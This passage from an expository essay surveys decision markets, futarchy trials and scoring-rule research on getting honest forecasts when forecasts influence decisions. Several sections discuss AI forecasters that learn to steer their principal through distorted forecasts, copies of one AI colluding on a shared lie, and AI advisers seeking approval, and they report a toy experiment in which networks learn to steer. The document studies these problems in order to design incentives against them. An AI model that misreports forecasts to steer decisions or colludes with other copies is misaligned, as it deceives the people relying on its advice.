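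The same thing can happen if an outside event affects both the choice and the outcome, which epidemiologists call confounding. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines that the fate of North Korea's leader affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of being elected and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Bets on an attack if Clinton wins would then partly reflect the news from North Korea, not only what Clinton would do in office.

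### The coin market

These examples matter most for futarchy, Hanson's proposal that people should vote on what they want and then adopt whichever policies bettors in prediction markets expect to achieve it. The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that futarchy is fundamentally flawed because prices show correlation, not causation, even when they determine the decision. Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, then turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market there.

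The market offered shares in two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin, with a 59% chance of being one that always landed heads and a 41% chance of being one that always landed tails. Traders would learn which type it was 24 hours before the market closed. Shares in the coin with the higher closing price would pay $1 each if it landed heads, and everyone who had bet on the other coin would get their money back.

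Coin A was the better coin on the information available at the start, but coin B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. The traders had good reason to buy coin B. They would win if it was all heads, and if it was all tails, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. They could lose only if the market chose the wrong coin after the announcement, and a 14% chance of such an error would make 90 cents a fair price.

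The trial therefore confirmed that prices can differ greatly from causal estimates. It did not produce a bad decision, because traders knew what coin B was by the time the market closed. Choosing after the announcement gives about an 84% chance of heads, much higher than choosing either coin in advance.

Dynomight then proposed a version that could go wrong. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that traders learn what coin B is. If traders expect the market to choose coin B unless they learn that the coin is all tails, a share in it is worth about 74 cents. Half the time, the market will close before traders learn anything and will choose coin B. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the market would make the same choice if coin A had a 70% chance of heads.

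In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both versions, but argues that the bias arises only if new information comes out after traders set prices and somebody then uses it to decide. If the time of the decision is uncertain, Hanson would open a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. A share in coin B would then count only if the principal chose B at once, so it would be worth 59 cents.

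The Manifold article compares the problem to gerrymandering, a real weakness that careful design can limit. It argues that the coin market was artificial because traders knew the exact odds and that an announcement was coming. But traders don't seem to need exact odds for the bias to arise. Traders in a real company would often expect managers to learn something before deciding, and that is enough to bias the prices.

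### Testing the remedies

Hanson's main remedy is to let market prices determine the decision. If the energy company promised to build the plant with the higher closing price, building wind would no longer be a sign that the company had won the contract. Solar would trade at 60 cents and wind at 50, and the company would build solar. The prices would correctly reflect what the traders know, but ignoring what its managers know would lower the company's chance of a profit from 65% to 60%.

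Hanson would therefore let insiders trade. A manager who knows that the company has won the contract can profit by buying wind shares until they reach 80 cents, and the company then builds wind. This recovers the lost five points. With other starting prices, however, the manager might profit more by misleading the market, as any other last trader might. Insider trading helps less if the managers keep the decision for themselves. A manager who knows there is no contract also knows that the company won't build wind, so has nothing to gain by correcting the wind price of 80 cents.

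Some critics argue that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem, because its decision can reveal what other traders know. Suppose a company will be worth $100 million in good times and $60 million in bad times, which are equally likely. Buying the naming rights to a stadium would reduce its value by $5 million either way. If traders expect a proposal to buy them to pass 75% of the time in good times and 25% in bad times, they will value the company at $85 million if it passes and $70 million if it fails. The market then favors a wasteful proposal because its passing is a sign of good times. These critics call futarchy parasitic, since traders profit from betting on the company's general prospects while the company loses money on bad decisions.

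The argument is stronger for early prices than for closing prices. If the company always follows the closing prices, and these are $85 million for passing and $70 million for rejection, the proposal will pass in good and bad times alike. Passing is then no longer good news, and its price should fall to $75 million. The price for rejection might stay at $70 million if traders still thought that only bad news could lead to rejection. But a trader could get the proposal rejected by buying at that price until it rose just above $75 million. The company would then be worth $80 million on average, and the trader would profit. The mistaken belief can last only if nobody has the money and confidence to bet against it, which may often be true of a small market, or if important information is still coming out at the close.

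Hanson would also announce the time of the decision in advance, measure prices over a short period just before it, and pay more for information that traders reveal before that period begins. These measures would have been enough for Bailey's coin market, but they can make manipulation easier. Making the better action look worse works only for someone who trades last, and with a fixed closing time, everyone knows when the last trade will be. Averaging prices over a longer period reduces the last trade's influence but leaves more time for new information to come out.

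The remaining remedy is to leave part of the decision to chance. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, because this does less harm than randomly adopting proposals that would have failed. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but estimates of what happens with it might still be biased.

A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would have to count only the random rejections, and the stadium example suggests it would. The company is worth $70 million on average after an ordinary rejection and $90 million after a random one. Ordinary rejections are 20 times as common, so a market that counts both would give a price of about $71 million, barely better than $70 million. A market that counts only random rejections would give a price of $90 million. Comparing this with the $85 million for adoption correctly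 shows the stadium deal loses $5 million. But this market would cancel its trades 97.5% of the time, so traders would have little reason to study the proposal unless the company scaled up the payments.

In a more thorough version that Hanson has also described, the principal rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to make the decision. Traders bet on what will happen in that case, when the choice can't be a sign of anything. But the principal will want to use the prices the other 35 times out of 36, when the trades don't count. A contractor that could gain $1 million by keeping the price of its own proposal high could afford to lose up to $35 million the one time in 36 that its bets counted.

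### Laboratory studies of manipulation

Nobody can tell whether a market has given bad advice without knowing how the rejected action would have turned out. In a laboratory, researchers know this because they set the odds themselves.

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) report what they believe was the first experiment on how people behave in decision markets when they have no stake in the decision. Each of two urns held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and the principal wanted to draw a black ball. The participants, recruited online, knew what was in both urns and traded for eight rounds in two markets, one for each urn. To take part, people had to answer every question correctly in a test of the rules, which excluded nearly half of those who tried.

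Participants manipulated prices when they traded alone and the principal always, or almost always, chose the urn with the higher price. When the researchers told them that one other person was trading too, the manipulation disappeared. A rule that sometimes chose the urn with the lower price led to more wrong decisions than one that never did. Teschner and colleagues conclude that manipulation may not be a serious problem in practice, and that random choice may therefore do more harm than good.

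This result is more encouraging than the theory, in which a second informed trader often has no reason to correct an inflated price. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and participants earned about $2.50 on average, so they had little time or reason to look for a profitable lie. Professional traders with more at stake might find one. The experiment also couldn't test for decision selection bias, because the principal never learned anything about the urns that the traders didn't already know.

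Manipulators do much more damage when they don't mind losing money. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, studied an ordinary prediction market in which eight traders each received a clue, correct two times in three, about which of two events had occurred. Forecasters watched the trading to decide how to divide their money between the two events. In one of the three treatments, 16 of the 20 rounds also had a manipulator, who knew which event had occurred, held a third of all the money in the market, and was paid only for the forecasters' mistakes.

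Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and the best forecast from all the clues was 0.69 in one treatment and 0.59 in another, where traders had more cash. With manipulators it was 0.02, so the prices were useless as forecasts, though unaccepted offers to buy and sell still contained some information. Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favor the manipulators, and ran only one session of 20 rounds for each treatment. In the earlier experiments they review, manipulators had to bear their own trading losses and mostly failed.

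Distrust of a market can also lead to bad decisions. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were present. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none.

In 2026, Deck and colleagues reported early results from a laboratory decision market at Chapman University. Participants were fully informed. Some groups coordinated perfectly and made the best decisions, while others failed to coordinate. The planned sessions with uninformed traders should be a harder test.

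### Trials with real decisions

Outside the laboratory, people usually don't learn how the rejected options would have done. A trial run by Kleros, a blockchain company, avoided part of this problem by choosing one option at random. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes how 113 people used real money to trade on 16 films in March 2026. They forecast the score that Clément Lesaege, the company's chief technology officer, would give each film if he watched it. A score of 50 would put a film in the middle of those he had rated. Lesaege then watched five of the films.

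| Film | Reason for watching it | Market forecast | Lesaege's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Among the market's top three | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | Among the market's top three | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | Among the market's top three | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | Lesaege's own choice | 61 | 76 |

The market's three recommendations received the three lowest scores. Kleros emphasizes that the market's average error was 32 points, compared with 38 for a film-rating site and 42 for ChatGPT without access to Lesaege's history. With that access, ChatGPT's average error was 19. Guessing 50 for all five films, which requires no information about them, would have given an average error of 22, 10 points lower than the market's.

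Kleros attributes some of the overestimation to selection, since Lesaege is more likely to watch and rate films that he expects to enjoy. The trial's rules may have added to this, because a bet counted only if Lesaege watched the film, and one way for that to happen was for him to pick it. Even honest traders therefore had a reason to forecast high. Five films are too few to judge the method, but the random draw did provide a comparison for the market's choices. For the second round, Lesaege selected all the candidate films himself.

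In another trial on Manifold, traders chose each move in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles, and won 4–3. A player choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the market's advice.

The largest trial with a comparison group took place at Optimism, an organization that runs a family of blockchains. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that in 2025 a market and an expert council each chose five projects from the same list of 22 for grants of 100,000 of the organization's tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets users had deposited with each project. After the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money.

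Two projects were on both lists. Over 84 days, deposits grew by about $32.5 million more for the market's selections than for the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also selected the worst performer on either list. Its forecasts were too high by about $200 million in total, perhaps because the traders had no real money to lose. *InfoFi Domain*, a report by people involved in running the market, describes the result as a 219-fold improvement in efficiency. Optimism concludes more cautiously that the market did at least as well as the council. One council participant objected that even this comparison was unfair, because the council had seen little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

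None of this shows that the market put the grants where they would do the most good. Traders forecast how much each project would grow if it received a grant, not how much the grant would add to that growth. Even with perfect forecasts, all the money could therefore have gone to projects that would have grown anyway.

Optimism could check for this because it could also observe the projects that received nothing. Its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cutoff, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts. The funded projects seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, the analysis could have missed a real effect. The Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets* describes the foundation's plan for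 a follow-up in which markets would award two grants of $450,000.

The AI safety company Geodesic used markets to choose research projects for MARS, a training program in Cambridge. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) lists nine proposals in three groups, and the company chose the proposal with the best forecasts in each group. Traders forecast results such as whether a project would produce a paper, whether a leading conference would accept it, and whether it would receive ten citations. The forecasts for acceptance and citations counted only if the project produced a paper.

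Bolton Bailey pointed out that this could favor the wrong project. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Another has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to achieve both. The second project has the higher average, at 73% against 60%, but the first is twice as likely to end with an accepted paper. Geodesic confirmed that its rule would choose the second project, but thought such a case unlikely and wanted to keep the rule simple. The results for the three chosen projects will show how accurate the forecasts were, but not whether the six rejected projects would have done better.

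MetaDAO, which runs decision markets for blockchain organizations, has the longest record of using markets to make real decisions. Traders bet on the price of an organization's token if a proposal passes and if it fails. According to the newsletter Bankless, the proposal passes if the first price averages at least 3% above the second. One proposal that passed was to destroy some of MetaDAO's tokens, against its own team's wishes, and another was to close a different organization's fund and return the money to investors. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams have used the system, and Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six new token launches in the last quarter of 2025.

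This record shows that organizations will follow a market even when the people in charge disagree with the result. It doesn't show that the decisions were good, because nobody knows what the tokens would have been worth if the decisions had gone the other way. The 3% margin protects against small biases, but in the stadium example the price for passing was 21% higher than the price for failing. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for people to raise the price for passing their own proposals without adding matching value for token holders. It concludes that such markets still need human reviewers to screen proposals.

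## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts?

In the decisions considered so far, an adviser could affect the outcome only by changing which action the principal took, and the principal had listed the actions in advance. But people also react to forecasts in ways that nobody has listed. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, some readers will withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. The newspaper gives a single forecast, with no list of actions, and still influences the event used to score that forecast.

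*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its current name. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a statement that performs an act, such as making a promise. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had already studied public forecasts that change people's behavior, and *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) starts from their work.

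A forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. At least one exists if the chance of the event changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. Reporting a fixed point is the natural standard of honesty here, because the forecaster still believes the forecast after making it, but ordinary scoring rules don't reward forecasters for doing so.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is wrong

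Suppose an analyst, paid by the Brier rule, forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. If the analyst forecasts 70%, the chance of a run is 70%, so 70% is a fixed point. Each percentage point the analyst adds to the forecast raises the chance of a run by a quarter of a percentage point.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.790 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.795 |
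| 90% | 75% | 0.790 |
| 100% | 77.5% | 0.775 |

The analyst does best by forecasting 80%. That forecast is wrong by 7.5 points, and it makes the run more likely.

A small exaggeration brings only a tiny penalty for inaccuracy, because the Brier penalty is the square of the error. But even a small exaggeration makes the event more predictable, and the analyst is paid more for forecasting predictable events. At a fixed point, the analyst's payment rises with exaggeration at a rate equal to the slope of the scoring rule's curve times the forecast's influence on the event. At 70%, the Brier curve has a slope of 0.4 and the influence is 0.25, so the rate is 0.1. The rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence or the curve is flat at that point, as the Brier curve is at 50%.

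Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point if the reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. This result leaves aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero.

The damage can be much greater when there are several fixed points. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the actual chance of a run match the forecast. But the forecast that scores best under the Brier rule is 100%, which makes the actual chance about 95%. If the analyst had forecast 10% instead, the forecast would have been accurate and the bank would probably have survived.

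### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

With two outcomes, the error in the analyst's best report, unless that report is 0% or 100%, is

influence × (slope of the curve) ÷ (rate at which the slope changes),

with all three measured at the report. For the Brier rule at 80%, this is 0.25 × 0.6 ÷ 2, or 0.075, as in the table. The principal therefore needs a curve whose slope is always small compared with how sharply it bends.

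The exponential curve e^(Kp) has this property. Its slope divided by the slope's rate of change is 1/K everywhere, so the principal can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a large enough K. Oesterheld and colleagues use such curves to prove that a principal can get almost honest forecasts of a yes-or-no event if it knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence. If that limit is 0.25, a K of 25 keeps the error within one percentage point.

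The drawback of this rule is that its incentives are very uneven. With K at 25, a small misreport costs the analyst about 270,000 times as much near 75% as near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has uneven incentives, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A human analyst would have a lot of money at stake in one range and very little in another, and an AI trained on such a rule might never learn to forecast well where the stakes are low.

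Even an almost honest analyst may prefer one fixed point to another. The exponential curve rises throughout, so in the example with three fixed points, the analyst would choose the forecast of 90% and help cause the run. A mirror-image curve would favor 10%. The principal therefore has to know which outcome it wants, as it did when it paid a single adviser a bonus for success.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts that are arbitrarily close to honest. When a forecast has a small influence on the outcome, the worst-case error under any rule is at least proportional to that influence.

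Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to measure these errors, using the Brier rule and simple linear reactions. With two outcomes and an influence of 0.25, the largest possible error is 12.5 points. They also generated random reactions for five outcomes and obtained results for 948 of them. The straight-line distance between the five forecast probabilities and the five true ones averaged 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. The simulated worlds were artificial and the random reactions were often strong, so the figures show what can happen when a forecast strongly affects the outcome and are not estimates of real forecasters' errors.

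### Forecasters who take the reaction as given

The analyst exaggerates because they consider the public's reaction when choosing a forecast. A computer program that ignores this reaction might instead forecast the chance of a run, measure how often runs follow that forecast, and use that frequency as its next forecast. If the forecasts settle down, they settle at a fixed point, where the forecast equals the frequency of runs that follows it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, meaning that it is the best response to the data it produces.

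In the example with three fixed points, the program would end up at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. It does not favor either result, so it is not steering, but a poor starting point can still lead to a bank run. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same concern about forecasts that shape events yet pass every feasible test of accuracy, and asks whether such forecasts are valuable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also end up close to fixed points if each trader has only a small weight, presumably because no trader can move the price far enough to gain much from the outcome's reaction to it.

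A principal that can't rely on forecasters to ignore their influence could investigate them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that is more likely to catch bigger lies and a fine for those it catches. In the first bank example, the analyst exaggerates by 10 points without audits. If the expected fine is half the square of the exaggeration, the analyst exaggerates by 5 points. If the expected fine for the same exaggeration is nine times as large, the analyst exaggerates by 1 point. No fine removes the exaggeration completely, because the expected fine for a very small lie is less than the analyst gains from it.

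Chan proposes paying the analyst a flat salary instead of paying for accuracy, so that lying risks a fine and gains the analyst nothing. But the auditor must then be able to tell what an honest analyst would have said, and Chan acknowledges that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one. Chan also finds it unclear how to impose the cost of an audit on an AI system.

The audit also needs a standard for honest forecasts, and Chan uses the chance the event would have had if no forecast had been made. That works for the bank, where this chance is also the fixed point. But in Chan's model of an election, a confident forecast keeps the favorite's supporters at home. If a candidate has an 80% chance of winning without a forecast, publishing that figure lowers the chance to 69%, so the forecast that passes the audit is wrong once voters have seen it.

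### Asking for a forecast of each reaction

Sometimes no forecast can be right. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecast is 90%, these patients get extra care and their chance of dying falls to 20%, but if the forecast is 20%, they get no extra care and their chance is 90%. A program that keeps retraining on the results would swing back and forth between the two forecasts.

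The best-scoring forecast under the Brier rule is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care. Without that care, nine out of ten patients die. The 70% forecast scores 0.87 on average, compared with at most 0.59 for any forecast above 70%.

The hospital can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one assuming it gives extra care and one assuming it doesn't. Answers of 20% and 90% are then both correct, whatever the hospital does with them. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts solve the problem in general if the forecast affects the outcome only through the conditions it lists. If the only assumption is a diagram of what can affect what, this requirement is also necessary, because without it some possible world that fits the diagram has no correct forecast.

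But this again gives the forecaster a reason to steer the hospital's decision. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.84 if the hospital gives extra care and 0.91 if it doesn't, because death without extra care is more predictable than survival with it. The forecaster can therefore gain by claiming that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95%. The hospital then withholds the care, so it never tests the claim.

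Forecasters may even lie about the action that the principal does take. Suppose a company's plant has a 50% chance of making money, and the company will replace it only if the adviser gives a new plant at least a 95% chance. The adviser thinks the new plant's chance is 90%. If the adviser reports 90%, the company keeps the old plant and the expected Brier payment is 0.75. Reporting 95% gets the new plant built and raises the expected payment to about 0.91. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can rule out such lies if it rewards accuracy and pays more for some honest forecasts than for others, because principals may react to forecasts in so many ways. This remains true even if every action has some chance of being taken, unless the principal also adjusts the scores, for instance by dividing them by those chances.

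Boeken and colleagues propose removing the part of the score that depends on how predictable the outcome is. For the Brier rule, that leaves only (p − q)², the squared gap between the forecast p and the true chance q. The principal doesn't know q, so it can't calculate the squared gap from one result, but it can estimate it from two.

Suppose the hospital gives two similar patients the same treatment, and both have the same forecast chance of death. It counts a death as 1 and a survival as 0, subtracts the forecast from each result, and multiplies the two differences to get the forecaster's penalty. If the forecast was 20%, two deaths give a penalty of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and two survivals give 0.04. One of each gives −0.16, which is a reward. On average, the penalty equals the square of the difference between the forecast and the true chance, so it averages zero if the true chance is 20%.

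An honest forecaster now expects the same payment whether or not the hospital gives extra care, so the forecaster has no financial reason to argue against it. But the payment doesn't discourage the forecaster from doing so either, since lying about the untested option still carries no financial penalty. The method also needs at least two comparable cases for each action taken, which a hospital may have but a company building one power plant does not.

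### Two forecasters in competition

With two forecasters, a single case is enough. Hudson's zero-sum payment gives each of them their own score minus the other's. Under the Brier rule, the first forecaster's expected payment is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action taken and q is the true chance. Predictability has dropped out because it affects both scores equally. Given the other's report, each forecaster does best by being honest about whichever action the principal takes. If both are honest about both actions, each expects zero whatever the principal does, so neither gains by changing the action.

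This alone would not guarantee a good decision, because the forecasters could tell the same lie about an action and prevent the principal from testing it. Hudson's proof that such a lie can't last assumes that the principal believes the more favorable forecast for each action.

In the simplest version of the argument, two forecasters both know that a patient in the hospital has an 80% chance of surviving with extra care and a 10% chance without it.

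1. In equilibrium, both forecasters expect zero. Either could guarantee zero by copying the other's whole report, and the two payments always sum to zero, so neither can expect more.
2. No forecast can make any action look better than the best action really is. Suppose one forecaster says that 95% of patients would survive without extra care. The hospital withholds the care, and the other forecaster can say 10% without changing that decision, because the hospital listens only to the more favorable forecast. The honest forecaster then expects to gain 0.85², or about 0.72, which contradicts the first step.
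3. Nobody can understate the best action. Suppose both say that only 5% would survive with extra care. If one of them switches to 80%, the hospital gives the care, and that forecaster expects to gain 0.75², or about 0.56. This again contradicts the first step.

So the hospital gives extra care, and both forecasters report honestly what they expect from it. Their forecasts for the rejected action may still be somewhat wrong, but not by too much, because if one forecaster is far enough off, the other can profit by making a forecast for that action favorable enough that the hospital chooses it.

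A principal may find it hard to ignore the less favorable of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson shows that with two forecasters, a principal who ranks actions by expected utility can average the forecasts instead. With three forecasters, averaging can fail. Suppose solar has an 80% chance of success and wind has 60%, but all three forecasters say 0% for solar and 60% for wind. If one of them switches to 100% for solar and 0% for wind, the averages are 33% for solar and 40% for wind, so the principal still chooses wind. No forecaster can expose the lie alone, so it is an equilibrium. Two forecasters acting together could expose it and profit at the third's expense, so letting forecasters cooperate helps the principal here.

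The principal can also choose at random which forecaster to believe, or choose at random among several actions. A single adviser is sure to be honest about every action only if each has some chance of being taken. With competing forecasters, the principal can choose only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the true probabilities of the outcomes, and still get honest forecasts for all of those actions. The hospital would never have to give a treatment it believed to be deadly.

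Another rule makes every lie costly, at least in theory. The principal takes an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. But real forecasts almost always differ slightly, so the principal would choose more or less at random.

Listing every possible action in detail may be impractical. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts may still influence what the professor orders there. Hudson solves this by splitting the options into two groups, asking for forecasts of what will happen if the search continues in each, and repeating the process with the better group. This finds the best of 1,024 meals in ten comparisons.

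### Does the competition have to be zero-sum?

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum payments can achieve this. Symmetric rules contain no information about which outcomes the principal likes. If such a rule paid honest forecasters more for some actions than for others, they would want those actions whether or not the principal did.

The 2024 version states the result for any symmetric rule under which every equilibrium leads to the best action and honest forecasts for it. The 2025 version uses a stricter definition, under which honesty about an action must be the best response whenever the principal takes that action, whatever the other forecasters report. It also allows an extra payment that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. These conditions narrow the claim somewhat, and it doesn't cover asymmetric payments such as shares in the principal's project.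 Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident when developers train an AI to make conditional forecasts.

### A toy experiment

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network with random settings determined the true probabilities. The simulated principal had random preferences and was more likely to take actions whose forecasts it preferred, though every action had some chance of being chosen.

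Training normally adjusts a network only to make its forecasts fit the results. Hudson's training also accounted for how each forecast would change the principal's choice, so the networks could learn to influence that choice. Hudson compared ordinary training for accuracy with two zero-sum versions. In one, the network competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, parts of the network were randomly switched off to produce two slightly different forecasts, which then competed.

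The experiment measured accuracy for the actions the principal took, accuracy across all eight actions, and the principal's utility. The network with ordinary training made the most accurate forecasts for the chosen actions, the only forecasts that could be checked against results, but it gave the worst advice. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at that point the principal's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's utility kept rising.

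In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as training that ignored the effect on the principal's choice, which makes sense because identical forecasts always tie, so changing the choice can't change the payment. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson suggests this happened because the principal took a wider range of actions during training.

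These results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts, or gave only the better half of the actions a chance of being chosen. But they come from a very small world in which the competitors were versions of the same network. The experiments didn't test what happens when one forecaster knows much more than the other.

### When forecasters know different things or work together

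Forecasters can again have a reason to steer the decision when they have different information. A forecaster who knows that a rival has badly underrated an action is in the same position as the last trader in a decision market, with the rival's forecast in place of the previous price. Suppose solar has an 80% chance of success and wind 75%, and the rival is right about solar but gives wind only 20%. Saying 81% for wind gets it built and earns an expected 0.55² − 0.06², or about 0.30, while honest forecasts would get solar built and earn nothing.

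Using two copies of one AI model would give both forecasters the same information. But Hudson's proof assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed. A copy might instead reason that the other copy's report will always match its own. Every report would then seem to earn zero, so neither copy would have a reason to be honest.

Collusion is also a problem because the two payments always sum to zero, so the forecasters lose nothing in total by telling the same lie. In the hospital example, only the 0.56 that either could gain by deviating stops them from both dismissing the extra care. If they can make a binding agreement, or if someone pays them more than that to stick to the lie, they can both keep lying.

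### Dividing the work instead

Oesterheld has suggested a simpler way to use two advisers. One makes a recommendation and is paid by utility. The other sees the recommendation, then makes a forecast and is paid by an ordinary scoring rule. In the hospital example, the first would recommend extra care and the second would forecast an 80% chance of survival. Neither has a reason to steer, as long as they don't share their earnings.

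This works even if the advisers know different things, which is a large advantage over Hudson's current scheme. The choice reflects only what the recommender knows, although the principal could let the recommender consult others.

Hudson objects to paying an adviser by the principal's utility mainly because the principal must be able to measure that utility. The outcome might also change what the principal values, or stop it from reporting its utility truthfully. Competing forecasters earn nothing from a happier principal, so they have no such reason to interfere with its judgment. But to use them, the principal has to compare whole forecasts before acting. If there are many possible outcomes, that may be much harder than judging one result afterwards.

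Competition can also serve a wider range of preferences. The sports league that wants an even match can ask two competing forecasters about each possible opponent and pick the opponent whose forecast is closest to 50%. For a principal that wants the highest expected utility and can measure the result, dividing the work seems safer, because it doesn't depend on the forecasters knowing the same things.

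A contest with a single prize for the best score is also zero-sum, but it rewards extreme reports because the prize depends only on who is ahead, whereas Hudson's payment depends on how far ahead a forecaster is. Witkowski and colleagues describe the winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, who modeled what rivals would submit and then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. They prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly best if the reports and results alone determine the winner, because there are finitely many possible winners and infinitely many possible reports.

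Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. With two forecasters and Brier scores between 0 and 1, the first wins with probability

1/2 + (own score − other's score)/2,

so the chance of winning rises and falls with the zero-sum payment. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance and expects a rival to say 90%. Honesty gives a 50.5% chance of winning, while a report of 95% lowers it to about 49.4%. One such lottery is only slightly better than a coin toss at finding the better forecaster. But if the organizers run a separate lottery for each of many independent events and give the prize to whoever wins the most, the chance that it goes to the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows.

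## What if the adviser has a stake in the decision or must pay to learn?

So far we have assumed that the adviser cares only about the payment and already knows what the principal wants to find out. Many advisers don't fit these assumptions. An engineer may own land next to the proposed wind farm, a consultant may hope for follow-up work, and an AI adviser may have learned to seek approval. Good advice may also take months of research that the principal can't observe.

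### Deducting the adviser's private benefit

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and will get a small kickback if the mayor books the hall.

Suppose the mayor values a ceremony in the park at 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a ceremony in the hall at 6 in any weather. The mayor therefore books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, earns a Brier payment, and values the kickback at 0.20.

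| Report | Mayor's choice | Expected Brier payment | Kickback | Total | Total if the mayor deducts 0.20 for booking the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Park | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 40% | Hall | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The lie reduces the forecaster's payment for accuracy by only 0.01 and brings in 0.20. If the mayor knows about the kickback and subtracts it from the payment whenever the ceremony is in the hall, the forecaster is left with only the Brier score and has no reason to lie.

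Boutilier calls this kind of payment a compensation rule and proves that every proper one has the same form:

payment = proper score − adviser's private benefit from the decision.

The private benefit may depend on the outcome as well as the decision. The adviser cares about the payment plus the private benefit, so honesty is best exactly when that total is a proper score. The adviser doesn't need to know how the mayor will decide, because the mayor can announce the score and promise to deduct the private benefit of whichever decision follows.

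The name comes from a version in which the principal compensates the adviser for any loss from not taking the adviser's favorite action. Suppose the forecaster also runs a food stall that would earn 0.50 from a dry ceremony in the park and nothing from a wet one. The forecaster now prefers the park whenever the chance of rain is below 60%. After a report of 50%, the mayor books the hall, pays the forecaster 0.30 if it stays dry, and collects 0.20 from the forecaster if it rains. Together with the 0.20 the forecaster gets when the ceremony is in the hall, this kickback leaves the forecaster with 0.50 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains, as if the ceremony had been in the park. The forecaster gains nothing by lying, but has no reason to be accurate either, because every report below 60% leads to the same total for a given weather outcome. A mayor who wants a careful forecast has to use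 a strictly proper score instead.

An adviser may also refuse to take part. If the mayor paid only a tenth of the Brier score and deducted the kickback, a forecaster who expected the mayor to book the hall anyway would do better to say nothing and keep the 0.20. To prevent this, an honest adviser's total must always be at least what their favorite decision would bring them. This can be expensive when the adviser's interests are large and opposed to the principal's. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing advisers whose interests are small or similar to the principal's, or whose job requires them to give a forecast.

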